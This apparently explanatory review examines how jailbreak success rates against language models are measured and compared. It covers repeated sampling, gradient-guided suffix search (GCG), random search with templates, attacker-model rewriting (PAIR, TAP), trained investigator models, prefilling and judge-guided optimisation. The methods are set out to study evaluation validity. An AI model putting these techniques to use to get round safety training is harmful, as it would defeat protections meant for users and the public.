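# Measuring how easily harmful behaviours can be elicited from language models by search and optimisation

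## What is being measured when researchers search for harmful behaviour?

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as instructions for a weapon or a convincing phishing email, and researchers test that training by attacking it. This practice is called red teaming, and an input that gets past the training is called a jailbreak. Red teaming began mostly as a way to collect examples of bad behaviour. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe a shift towards numbers, especially the attack success rate, which is roughly the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtained a harmful answer.

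Developers and researchers use the rate at which attacks succeed to argue that one model is safer than another, or that a new safeguard works. But that rate depends not only on the model but also on how the attacker searched, how long the search ran, and who decided what counted as harmful.

### Why one refusal settles little

At each step a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero the software always takes the most probable token, which is known as greedy decoding. Higher values flatten the distribution, so unlikely tokens come up more often. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) points out that Ollama, a program for running open models, uses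 a temperature of 0.8 by default, so some randomness is normal there.

The same model can therefore refuse a request once and answer it the next time. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models, twenty times each, varying only the temperature and the random seed. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received different verdicts on different tries. One request drew 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full answers. Random sampling doesn't explain all of this variation, because between 5% and 12% of requests changed verdict even under greedy decoding. Larsen attributes those changes to rounding differences in the hardware and noise in the judging.

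Safety training changes these probabilities so that, after a harmful request, the opening words of a refusal are very likely and those of an answer are unlikely. An answer usually remains possible because the function that turns a model's internal scores into probabilities gives every token a value above zero, although many systems then cut off the least likely tokens, which removes some responses altogether. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 plainly worded harmful requests. Under greedy decoding, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 samples, it gave at least one harmful response to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five models tested, the rate rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

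Those are small models, but somewhat newer and larger ones behave similarly at high temperature. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models, including Qwen3.8-27B, at a temperature of 2.0. For 14.5% to 38.2% of the prompts that a model refused under greedy decoding, at least one of ten samples was coherent and not a refusal, though not necessarily harmful. Nguyen and colleagues call the general pattern "probabilistic suppression rather than robust exclusion".

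### The parts of an experiment

A reader needs several pieces of information to interpret a success rate. Franco (2026) gives examples in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence.

The *target model* is the language model being tested and its fixed settings, such as the temperature and the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's message). Franco tested three, all from Anthropic: Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. A *goal* is one harmful request or behaviour that the search tries to elicit. The study used 7,826 goals in ten categories.

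The *search method*, or optimiser, proposes inputs, scores them and uses the scores to propose better ones. In Franco's most successful method, a second language model repeatedly rewrote the request based on the target's replies. Another method reworded the request once to make it more persuasive, and a third applied fixed disguises such as ciphers. The simplest search is blind sampling, where the same request is sent repeatedly in case one of the replies is harmful.

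An *attempt* is one input and the one response sampled from it. The *budget* limits how many attempts, model calls, arithmetic operations, dollars or hours the search may use. Budgets can differ widely within a single study. One of Franco's methods could make 96 attempts on a goal, with twelve rounds in each of eight parallel streams, while the persuasive rewording got one attempt.

A *judge* decides whether a response counts as a success. It may be a person, a classifier or another language model. Franco used a panel of five language models from five companies and required four of them to agree.

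Finally, a *counting rule* turns the verdicts into a rate. For a one-shot rate, each goal gets one attempt. A best-of-N rate counts a goal as a success if any of N attempts succeeds. Chouldechova and colleagues note that the name "attack success rate" is misleading because the figure normally measures the share of goals achieved, not the share of attacks that succeed. Franco, however, applied six fixed disguises to every goal and counted each disguised request separately, which gave 80 successes in 46,956 tries against Opus 4.8, or 0.17%. Counted by goal, the rate could be up to six times as high, or 1.0%, if each success involved a different goal. Both figures would be correct, so readers need to know the counting rule to interpret them.

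### What the search can see

Some search methods use only the text that the target model returns. Others use the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training, to compute gradients. A gradient shows how much a small change to each part of the input would raise the probability of a chosen output. A search method can use gradients to select promising changes before testing them, but without gradients it has to rely on the model's refusals, one response at a time.

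These two situations are usually called white-box and black-box access. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines them by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture, while a black-box attacker can send queries but knows little or nothing about the system. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives definitions closer to daily practice with language models. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities of individual tokens. White-box access is full access, including gradients and the ability to train the model further.

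White-box tests assume an attacker stronger than most real ones, but NIST recommends them because they test a system against the worst case. Black-box tests, which include all of Franco's, are closer to the position of an outsider attacking a commercial service. A successful black-box search shows that an attacker doesn't need stolen weights, though a search with gradients might still succeed where a black-box one fails.

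### From one attempt to many

Behind all these experiments stands one quantity. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call it the elicitation probability: the probability that a response sampled for a fixed input shows the behaviour. In symbols,

p(x) = P[B(o) = 1],

where x is the input, o is a response that the target model samples for x, and B(o) is 1 if the response shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. A single attempt yields only a yes or a no. The probability behind it can lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and it belongs to an input and a target model together. A change of temperature or system prompt can change it.

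Suppose a tester sends x once. The attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the tester sends it N times, each time in a fresh conversation, the attempts are independent and their failure probabilities multiply, so that all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If an input elicits harmful behaviour in 1% of responses (p = 0.01), the probability that at least one of 392 responses (N = 392) is harmful is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 0.98. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because an earlier study had sampled that many responses per request, eight under each of 49 decoding settings, and compared the result with that of a rival method that got only one response. The same model therefore looks safe against this input when judged on one response, but almost certain to fail when judged on 392.

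The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that p is the same throughout. Independence holds for blind sampling but not for a search that learns from each reply. The second assumption fails when p is averaged over goals that differ in difficulty. For example, a pair of goals with p = 0.01 each has an expected one-shot rate of 1%, and so does a pair with p = 0.02 and p = 0. After 392 attempts per goal, the expected best-of-N rate is 98% for the first pair but about 50% for the second, because repeated attempts never succeed on the goal with p = 0.

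Judges' mistakes accumulate over repeated samples in the same way. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000, then a goal that never yields a harmful response still has a 63% chance of being counted as a success after 10,000 samples. Large best-of-N figures, such as the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, are therefore reliable only if the judge has a very low false-positive rate. The success rate in that experiment probably does rise with more samples, but the exact size of the rise depends on the judge.

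### Three questions behind one rate

People quote attack success rates in answer to three different questions.

The question of existence is whether any input produces the behaviour. If the question is taken literally, the answer is almost always yes, because nearly every response has some probability above zero. A more useful question is whether some input has a p(x) of at least a set threshold, such as one half. A single success shows only that p(x) is above zero for one input, not that it reaches the threshold. A failed search cannot establish that no such input exists, because the inputs it never tried vastly outnumber those it did.

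Researchers can measure how much search it takes to find an example of harmful behaviour, in attempts, money or hours. The result applies only to a particular search method with a particular kind of access to the model. Nguyen and colleagues observe that a successful example demonstrates a vulnerability but does not establish how much effort an attack requires.

The average of p(x) over the inputs people send, most of which are unrelated to attacks, measures how often the behaviour appears in ordinary use. Even a small average can matter at scale. Angell and colleagues calculate that at a frequency of one in a million, a service with a million queries a day produces one harmful response a day on average. Jones and colleagues put test sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, compared with billions a day in deployment.

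How often a model responds unsafely and how many prompts can make it do so are separate measurements, and more sampling can change one without changing the other. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026), raising the number of samples per prompt from 5 to 150 left the share of unsafe responses from a Qwen model almost unchanged, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but about doubled the number of prompts known to produce an unsafe response, from 771 to 1,554. Five samples per prompt were enough to estimate how often the model failed on that set of prompts, but far too few to find out which prompts could make it fail.

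The three answers can differ widely. Suppose a model receives ten million messages a day, and one in a thousand asks in plain words for help with a particular dangerous goal. For each of these messages, p = 0.000001. An odd phrasing of the same request, which no ordinary user would write, has p = 0.8, and a good black-box search finds it after about 2,000 attempts.

For this model, a prompt exists that elicits the harmful behaviour with a probability well above one half. Finding it takes about 2,000 attempts, so a tester who stops at 100 will probably report a success rate of zero. Repeatedly sampling the plain request would take a million attempts on average to produce the behaviour. In ordinary use, the behaviour occurs in one message in a billion, or once every hundred days. A headline could truthfully call the model broken, resistant or almost perfectly safe, depending on which of these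 measures it used.

The answers can also change independently. Suppose someone publishes the odd phrasing and one message in a million now copies it. Although the model hasn't changed, the frequency of harmful responses rises about 800-fold, to roughly eight a day, and the next attacker needs one or two attempts where the first needed 2,000.

The answer that matters depends on who is asking. A developer about to release a model needs to know how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use, and is well placed to measure it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying past conversations with the new model's responses in place of the old ones. OpenAI does not expect this method to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages, so it would miss the invented model's failure, and the company keeps adversarial testing for such cases.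 Developers also make statements about whether any input can produce a harmful behaviour. Anthropic reports that it has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1, which carries more weight the harder Anthropic looked. Franco's tree search obtained harmful responses from the same model on 8.75% of goals. Both reports can be true, since Franco's goals range from ransomware to trademark misuse and few would count as critical.

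Outside evaluators seldom have private conversations to replay, so they mostly study whether a harmful behaviour can be elicited at all and how much search that takes. What they can find depends on their access to the model. Regulators need to know how much search particular attackers would need, and how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI as requiring signatories to test with methods that match both the abilities of likely misusers and the way people will use the model. A success rate does not meet that requirement if it was obtained with more search than any real attacker could carry out, or so little that almost anyone could exceed it, unless someone converts it into an estimate for realistic conditions.

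For researchers who invent attacks, the amount of search required is a natural measure, because a better method reaches the same goals with less search. Many of these researchers don't need a success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that red teaming often serves as an "existence proof", where finding one unexpected failure is useful however often it occurs. They object when people turn a collection of such failures into a percentage and compare it with another percentage.

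## How do the main search methods work?

Blind sampling draws responses to the same input until an unlikely one appears. Every other search method changes the input and needs a score that shows whether each change helped. Scoring whether the response was harmful is of little use at the start, because harmful responses are still too rare. If an edit raises the elicitation probability from one in a million to one in ten thousand, a tester who samples twenty responses before the edit and twenty after it will almost certainly see only refusals. Search methods therefore score something that changes sooner, such as the probability of an agreeable first sentence or a judge's rating out of ten.

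### Gradient-guided token search

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), and more than thirty later methods are based on it. GCG appends a 20-token suffix to a request written in plain language. It changes one token of the suffix at a time, leaving the request unchanged, and returns the optimised suffix.

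The score is the token-forcing loss. The tester chooses an opening t₁, …, t_T, usually a phrase that agrees to the request and restates it, and computes

L(x) = −[log p(t₁ | x) + log p(t₂ | x, t₁) + … + log p(t_T | x, t₁, …, t_{T−1})],

where x is the whole input, suffix included. The sum in brackets is the log-probability that the target model writes exactly this opening. The loss is 0 if the model is certain to write it, about 0.7 if the probability is one half, and about 4.6 if it is 1%. The search can read this number off the model's probabilities without sampling a response, so scoring a suffix uses a model call but not an attempt.

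Zou and colleagues' method targets an opening that restates the request, then relies on the model to continue as it began. This avoids the problems with targeting a complete harmful answer or only the first word. They rejected a complete answer because a request has many possible answers, some of which a given model is more likely to produce than the one the tester wrote down, and because a suffix tuned to one answer would not carry over to other requests. Targeting only the first word is too loose, because an input that told the model to forget the request and tell a joke would also make an agreeable first word likely.

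Finding a good suffix is hard because the number of options is so large. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, as in Llama 2, there are 640,000 possible single-token swaps at every step. GCG estimates the effect of all of them at once. A model represents each token v by a list of numbers, its embedding e_v. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient gᵢ of the loss with respect to the embedding at position i, and the estimate for putting v there is

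L(x with v at position i) ≈ L(x) + gᵢ · (e_v − e_{xᵢ}),

where e_{xᵢ} is the embedding of the token now in that position.

This straight-line extrapolation would be accurate for a tiny change, but the search has to jump from one token to another, and the loss can curve in between. *TAO-Attack* (2026) identifies one resulting distortion. The product in the formula grows with both the length of the jump and its alignment with the direction of improvement, so a distant token can rank high even if it is poorly aligned.

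GCG therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist candidate swaps. For each position it keeps the 256 tokens with the best estimates, which makes 5,120 candidates, and draws 512 of them at random. It then computes the true loss for each and makes the swap with the lowest loss. A 500-step run makes 256,000 of these exact loss evaluations. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) avoid the backward pass in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* by predicting the gradient from the model's internal activations, but GCG still evaluates the candidates' losses.

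Small differences in a search procedure can greatly change its success rate. AutoPrompt, an earlier method, picks one position in advance and tests swaps only there, while GCG tests swaps at all positions. With the same number of evaluations per step, AutoPrompt made Llama-2-7B-Chat reproduce 3% of a set of harmful strings exactly, and GCG 57%. On Vicuna-7B, a model with weaker safety training, the figures were 25% and 88%. Testing Llama 2 with AutoPrompt alone would have made it look almost immune. Results also depend on chance. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) used GCG for a different purpose, to find inputs that strongly activate a chosen direction inside a model, and prompts optimised in parallel often ended at drastically different losses.

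The method needs the model's weights, but the suffixes it finds can also work on other models. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on open models and tested them on commercial ones. Counting a goal as achieved if any of several suffixes worked, they reached success rates of 86.6% on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2, compared with 1.8%, 8.0% and 0% for the bare requests. During the second half of the optimisation, the loss on the open models continued to fall slowly while success on the commercial models started to decline, a sign that the suffix was overfitting to the open models.

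### Random search

In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) use a search method that doesn't need gradients. They put the goal into a hand-written template, append a 25-token suffix, and in each iteration replace a few neighbouring tokens at a random place in the suffix. The search keeps a change only if it raises the log-probability that the response begins with a chosen word, such as "Sure". A run can last 10,000 iterations, with up to ten restarts.

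This method requires only the probability of one token. At the time, OpenAI's service returned the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each step, which was enough. Anthropic's service returned no probabilities, so the method could not be used there. Even when probabilities were available, they were noisy. GPT-4 Turbo returned different values for identical queries at temperature zero with a fixed seed, so the search could not always distinguish improvements from random fluctuations.

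Most random proposals don't help, so a good starting point reduces how many the search needs. For harder requests, Andriushchenko and colleagues started from a suffix that had already worked on an easier one, a method they call self-transfer. They tested the effect of adding each component on 50 harmful requests. GPT-4 judged the responses, and only a score of 10 out of 10 counted as success. On Llama-2-Chat-7B, the template alone succeeded on 0% of requests and the template with random search on 50%. Adding self-transfer raised this to 100%. On Gemma-7B, the figures were 20%, 84% and 100%.

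On other models, the template accounts for most of the success. It reached 100% on GPT-3.5 Turbo without any search. The standard template failed completely on GPT-4o, but a version written for that model succeeded on 72% of goals before any search. On R2D2, a model trained specifically to withstand GCG, the standard template with search and self-transfer succeeded on 12% of goals, while a differently built template succeeded on 90% without search. The baseline for a random-search result is therefore the same template without search. Without that baseline, a reader can't tell whether the success rate is due to the optimiser or the template.

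### Language models that rewrite the prompt

Token searches usually produce gibberish suffixes, which are easy to filter out. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) had a language model write the inputs instead. In their method, Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), an attacker model receives the goal and writes a prompt. The target model responds, a judge scores the response, and the attacker uses the prompt, response and score to write a new prompt. The attacker sees the whole history, but the target receives each prompt in a fresh conversation. The attacker's instructions suggest one of three approaches: logical argument, an appeal to authority, or role play.

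PAIR needs only the text of the responses. For each goal, Chao and colleagues ran 30 streams of at most three rounds each, or up to 90 queries. With this budget, PAIR succeeded on 88% of 100 goals for Vicuna-13B, 48% for GPT-4, 4% for Llama-2-7B and 0% for Claude 2.1.

They compare these 90 queries with GCG's 256,000, but the two methods do different work per query. A GCG evaluation only computes the probability of a fixed string, while a PAIR query makes the target model write up to 150 tokens and also uses one call to the attacker model and one to the judge. The comparison is informative for an outsider who pays a company for every query or risks a ban, but arithmetic operations would be a fairer measure for a laboratory with its own copy of the model. PAIR's published averages, such as 10 queries per success on Vicuna, also leave out the queries spent on goals where it failed.

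*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduced Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which extends PAIR's chain of rewrites into a tree. In each round, an attacker model writes several variations of each prompt. An evaluator model discards the variations that seem unlikely to work, and the rest go to the target model. The evaluator then scores the target's responses, and TAP keeps only the highest-scoring prompts for the next round.

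Mehrotra and colleagues tested TAP without branching and then without pruning. Removing branching cut success on GPT-4 Turbo from 84% to 48%. Removing pruning kept success within 12 percentage points of the full method but almost doubled the number of queries to the target model. Pruning requires calls to the evaluator, so counting only target-model queries understates the computation TAP uses.

Recent work tries to get more information from each response. Tan, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnose Before You Refine*, replace the single mark with a judge that returns several probabilities in one call. Their search score is

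m = P(engage) × S,

where P(engage) is the probability that the response at least partly attempts the request and S, between 0 and 1, measures how concrete it is. A response that almost certainly engages (0.9) but contains hardly anything specific (0.1) scores only 0.09. The judge also rates relevance and completeness. If a response improves on earlier ones, the search instructs the attacker model to work on whichever of specificity and completeness is weaker. If progress stalls, it changes strategy, and when the strategies run out it restarts from the best conversation found in any of six parallel threads.

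With ten queries to the target model per goal, this method succeeded on an average of 84.4% of 100 goals across five open models from 2023 and 2024, compared with 72.6% for TAP and 58.8% for PAIR. On Claude Haiku 5.5, a recent small commercial model, the three methods succeeded on 19%, 15% and 2% of goals. The difference of four goals in 100 between this method and TAP is too small to rank them on that model, but both clearly did better than PAIR.

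### Investigator models

Most of the searches above start from scratch for each new goal. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) instead trained an investigator in advance. This is a language model that takes a desired response as input and writes a prompt likely to produce it. The investigator and the target model both start from Llama-3.1-8B, and training has three stages.

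The first is supervised training, which relies on the fact that getting a response to a given prompt is far easier than finding a prompt for a given response. Li and colleagues took 110,163 user prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and recorded the target model's response to each. They then trained the investigator to predict the prompt from the response. The resulting prompts are on the right topic but seldom strong enough. These prompts made the target model write 2.6% of a set of harmful strings exactly and elicited 42% of harmful behaviours.

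The second stage is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs. The investigator writes several prompts for the same wanted string, and the better prompt in each pair is the one that makes the target model more likely to produce that string. For harmful behaviours, the string is an opening that agrees to the request, as in GCG. Li and colleagues added a judge's score to the reward for these behaviours, because the investigator could otherwise get a high reward for prompts that produced the opening but then a harmless answer.

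DPO tends to settle on one trick, such as telling the model to repeat a given text. The third stage therefore rewards novelty. In each new round, the reward for a prompt x and a wanted string y is

log p_m(y | x) − λ log q(x | y),

where p_m is the target model's probability, q is the combined probability that the investigators from earlier rounds would write x, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A prompt that earlier investigators would readily have written loses reward, and an unfamiliar one gains it. The final investigator is the average of those from all rounds. Li and colleagues show that this procedure is a form of the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, a method from 1956 that builds a solution as a weighted average of successive simpler ones.

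After DPO alone, the investigator elicited 98.8% of 574 harmful strings and all 50 harmful behaviours. These figures are best-of-25, meaning that the investigator wrote 25 prompts per goal and the best was selected using the target model's probabilities. The Frank-Wolfe rounds made the prompts more varied but did not raise success, which was 97.7% on strings and 98% on behaviours for the combined investigator. The entropy of the prompts, a measure of how much they differ, rose from 0.1 to 3.4 for strings and from 0.3 to 2.1 for behaviours. Success rates don't measure this variety, which is useful to testers who want to find the different ways a model can fail.

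The example prompts that Li and colleagues print for the harmful strings task contain the harmful string and an instruction to repeat it. An exact match on such a prompt shows that the model will copy a threat when told to, which is much weaker evidence than the model composing one. Li and colleagues also list GCG's 57% and 56% beside their own results, but warn that the figures are not directly comparable, because GCG's come from Llama 2 and a different selection of goals.

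Prompts built for Llama-3.1-8B also worked on other models. They elicited 75.8% of the strings and 98% of the behaviours from the larger Llama-3.3-70B, 11.9% and 26% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 10.6% and 28% from GPT-4o when they replaced the system prompt. Some of this transfer may come from jailbreaks written by users, which WildChat can include. When Li and colleagues used UltraChat, a fully synthetic conversation dataset, for the supervised stage instead, success on behaviours stayed at 100% for Llama-3.1-8B but fell to 0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. For GPT-4o, it was 8% when they sent the prompt as an ordinary user message.

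Some behaviours, such as endorsing a common misconception, have no fixed wording. To elicit them, Li and colleagues train one model to write a response that fits a description of the behaviour and a second to find a prompt that produces that response. This method elicited 85% of 3,600 misconceptions within 25 samples each. In an earlier trial, a model trained to find prompts directly from the judge's score, without a target response, did no better than one given only supervised training.

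### From an agreeable opening to a harmful answer

The four families differ in what they need, what they spend and what they use in place of harm.

| Family | Access | Natural unit of cost | Do the inputs read as natural language? | What stands in for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided token search (GCG) | Weights, to compute gradients | Arithmetic operations | The request does, the suffix does not | Token-forcing loss on a fixed opening |
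| Random search | Probability of the first token of the response | Calls to the target model | The template does, the suffix does not | Probability of one agreeable word |
| Rewriting by a language model (PAIR, TAP and successors) | Text of the responses | Calls to the target model, plus attacker and judge calls | Yes | A judge's score |
| Investigator models | Probability of a whole chosen string | Training compute, then a few samples per goal | Mostly | Probability of the chosen string, sometimes with a judge's score |

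How closely a stand-in objective matches harm depends on how success is defined. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes definitions ranging from any response that isn't a refusal to one that is relevant, factually correct, in the right order and complete enough to use. Forcing the model's opening words targets the less demanding end of that range.

A line of probability shows what the token-forcing loss leaves out. Let a be the event that the response begins with the chosen opening. The elicitation probability of an input x is then

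p(x) = P(a | x) · P(harm | a, x) + P(not a | x) · P(harm | not a, x).

The loss measures only P(a | x). If a suffix raises that to 0.6, but the model continues harmlessly after the opening 95% of the time, the first term is 0.03. The loss can also understate the probability of a harmful answer, because it leaves out the second term, which covers harmful answers that begin in some other way.

Both errors occur in practice. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, show a GCG suffix that made Gemma 1.1 7B start with the chosen opening more than 60% of the time, but the model then completed the response harmlessly. Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, measured how common this is. They ran 800 GCG attacks on four models, labelled the responses by hand and counted only complete, realistic answers to the request as successes.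 On each model, about 90% of the attacks failed. Attacks that reached a lower loss drew fewer outright refusals but more incomplete or off-target answers, so the failure rate stayed above 80%.

Zhu and colleagues then removed the need for an optimiser by writing the opening into the model's response themselves, a technique called prefilling, and letting the model continue. Prefilling brings the loss to zero by construction. Direct refusals disappeared, but the failure rate remained high. Even a perfect optimiser of this loss could therefore fail on most goals, and we would learn little from such a failure about whether another input could get a harmful answer.

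The choice of opening also affects how often the search succeeds. Llama 3 typically begins its answers with "Here" and rarely with "Sure", so the standard "Sure" opening is unnatural for that model and the search has to force it. Zhu and colleagues chose openings for each model that were already likely and that often led to a harmful answer once in place. With these openings, GCG's success rate on Llama 3 rose from 16% to 70%. The model and the basic search procedure were the same, so the original 16% was largely due to a poor choice of opening.

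Geisler and colleagues changed GCG so that it no longer optimises only for a fixed opening. Their version samples responses during the search, has a judge score them, and changes the suffix to make the more harmful ones more likely. It tries to maximise the judge's average score over the model's responses, which equals p(x) if the judge is accurate. The success rate roughly doubled on Llama 3 8B, and rose from 2% to 50% on a version with circuit breakers, a defence added by further training. Almost every sampled response is a refusal at the start of the search, so the method also uses an agreeable opening or a harmful response from an earlier attack as a first example to steer towards.

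In some tests the forced string is the whole behaviour. *Claudini* (2026), a study in which AI agents write new attack algorithms, includes attacks on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. An attacker needs only the label "safe", so the attack can't fail later in the response. Each method optimised a suffix on one harmful query and then applied it to 40 others, and a lower loss on the first query did not always mean more successes on the rest. An existing method reached a loss of 0.01 and succeeded on 30% of the other queries, while one of the new algorithms stopped at 0.13 and succeeded on 80%.

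Scoring responses with a judge makes the search target harm more directly, but the search can then exploit the judge's mistakes. Tan and colleagues guard against this by using one judge to guide the search and two others to score the final results. In *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.1 for both roles. They had general-purpose prompt-improvement tools rewrite the system prompt to maximise GPT-5.1's danger score, which ranges from 0 to 1. The average score rose from 0.09 to 0.79 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.05 to 0.35 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They checked 25 responses by hand. Judging errors are unlikely to explain all of an increase as large as Qwen's, but a second judge would be needed to establish how much of it is real.

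## When can two attack success rates be compared?

Most claims based on attack success rates compare two of them. Chouldechova and colleagues use ideas from clinical trials and social science measurement theory to explain when such a comparison is sound.

### What a success rate estimates

Suppose that 65% of patients on a new drug survive for three years, against 40% on the standard treatment. That difference is a fact about the patients in the trial. The claim that the drug prolongs life goes further, because it treats the two percentages as estimates for a wider population. The claim that the drug is the better treatment goes further still, because side effects and cost may also matter. If the researchers had measured survival after two years in one group and three years in the other, the percentages would not be comparable, however many patients were in the trial.

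A tester measures an attack success rate on perhaps 100 harmful requests to estimate the chance of success over a much larger population of requests. Chouldechova and colleagues define that chance by its success criteria, goal distribution and conditions. The success criteria state which responses would count as harmful if someone could judge them perfectly. The goal distribution states which harmful requests the result should cover, and in what proportions. The conditions state what the attacker can see and change, and what resources the attacker has. Once these are fixed, a one-shot rate estimates the chance that a single response to a randomly drawn request meets the criteria, and a best-of-N rate estimates the chance that at least one of N responses does.

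A sound comparison needs what Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence, meaning that it makes sense to compare the two quantities. It also needs measurement validity, meaning that each published rate measures its own quantity accurately. The tester replaces the goal distribution with a list of requests and the success criteria with a judge, and either replacement can make the rate inaccurate. Using the same list and judge for both models is not enough, because the judge may make more mistakes on one model's responses than on the other's.

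Changing only the success criteria can reverse a result. In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) tested agents, which are language models that can operate software tools, on harmful tasks with several steps. Their first measure counted a run as a success if a judge model accepted that the agent had completed every phase of the attacker's plan. Their second gave marks for passing hand-written checks, such as whether the agent called the right tools in the right order. When the task description named the tools, GPT-5.1's rate on the first measure fell from 49.8% to 38.6%, while its score on the second rose from 31.4 to 36.7. The margins of error are 7 to 10 points, so neither change is certain. But the two measures can disagree, because an agent can satisfy a plan from its own knowledge without using a tool, which would count as a success only on the first measure. Talokar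 and colleagues also compared their method with a rival, X-Teaming, but left out success rates because the two methods define success differently.

### One response against 392

In 2023, Huang and colleagues published Generation Exploitation, an attack that varies decoding settings such as temperature but leaves the harmful request unchanged. They reported a success rate of 0.89 on Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that their method was more effective.

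Chouldechova and colleagues examined how Huang and colleagues obtained success rates of 0.89 for Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for GCG. For Generation Exploitation, Huang and colleagues sampled 392 responses per request, used a scoring model to pick the most promising one and sent that to the judge. For GCG, they ran 500 steps of optimisation and sampled a single response to the final suffix. The 0.89 therefore roughly estimates the chance that at least one of 392 responses is harmful, while the 0.31 estimates the chance that one particular response is, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. A fairer test would sample a response to each of 392 of the 500 suffixes that GCG produced during optimisation. Generation Exploitation might still have the higher success rate in that test, but we can't tell from the published numbers.

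Even success rates with the same name may not be comparable. Researchers use the label "Top-1" for at least two quantities: the share of goals on which at least one of several prompt templates succeeds, and the success rate of the single template that works on the most goals. If three templates each succeed on 30 of 100 goals, the second quantity is 30%, but the first could be anything from 30% to 90%, depending on how much the three sets of goals overlap. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that, for PAIR and another family of attacks, the best configuration missed goals that other configurations reached. A developer who patches only against the best configuration would leave the model vulnerable on those goals.

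### What temperature changes

Huang and colleagues reported that some decoding settings make models more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 requests, sampling 49 responses to each under every setting. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the one-shot rate stayed near 0.2 at all but the highest temperatures, but the best-of-49 rate climbed as the temperature rose.

The one-shot rate is an average over requests, so it can stay the same while the success probabilities of individual requests change. As the temperature rose, many requests became less likely to succeed on a given try, while others went from practically no chance to a small one, and these changes roughly cancelled out in the average. The best-of-49 rate rose because a small chance on each try can become a large chance over many tries. For example, a request with a 5% chance per try has about a 92% chance of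 succeeding at least once in 49 tries.

For that model, high temperature helped the attacker only in combination with many samples. For the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, the one-shot success rate rose more clearly with temperature, so a higher temperature gave the attacker some help even without repeated sampling.

### Resampling as the baseline

Many jailbreak studies report a baseline success rate for harmful requests with no attack applied. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. They gave each method about 50 tries per goal but sent each unmodified request only once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, that baseline was 0.31.

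Chouldechova and colleagues also gave the unmodified requests 50 tries, at a temperature of 2.0, and the rate rose to 0.83. The best of the 17 methods on that model, the random search of Andriushchenko and colleagues, had a reported rate of 0.88, and most of the others scored below 0.6. The two studies used different judges, so the difference between 0.83 and 0.88 means little. Even so, most of the methods' apparent advantage over the unmodified requests disappears once both get a similar number of tries.

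A temperature of 2.0 is unusually high, and text sampled at that setting can be garbled in ways that fool a judge. Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test at a more ordinary temperature of 0.8, sampling 100 responses from the same model for each of 50 requests. Some responses were still incoherent or unrelated to the request. None of their three judging procedures counted any successes when the model gave only one response per request. With 100 responses, a check for refusal phrases counted 100% of requests as successful, a trained classifier 80%, and a language model with a detailed scoring guide 50%. An informal check by hand gave about 42%.

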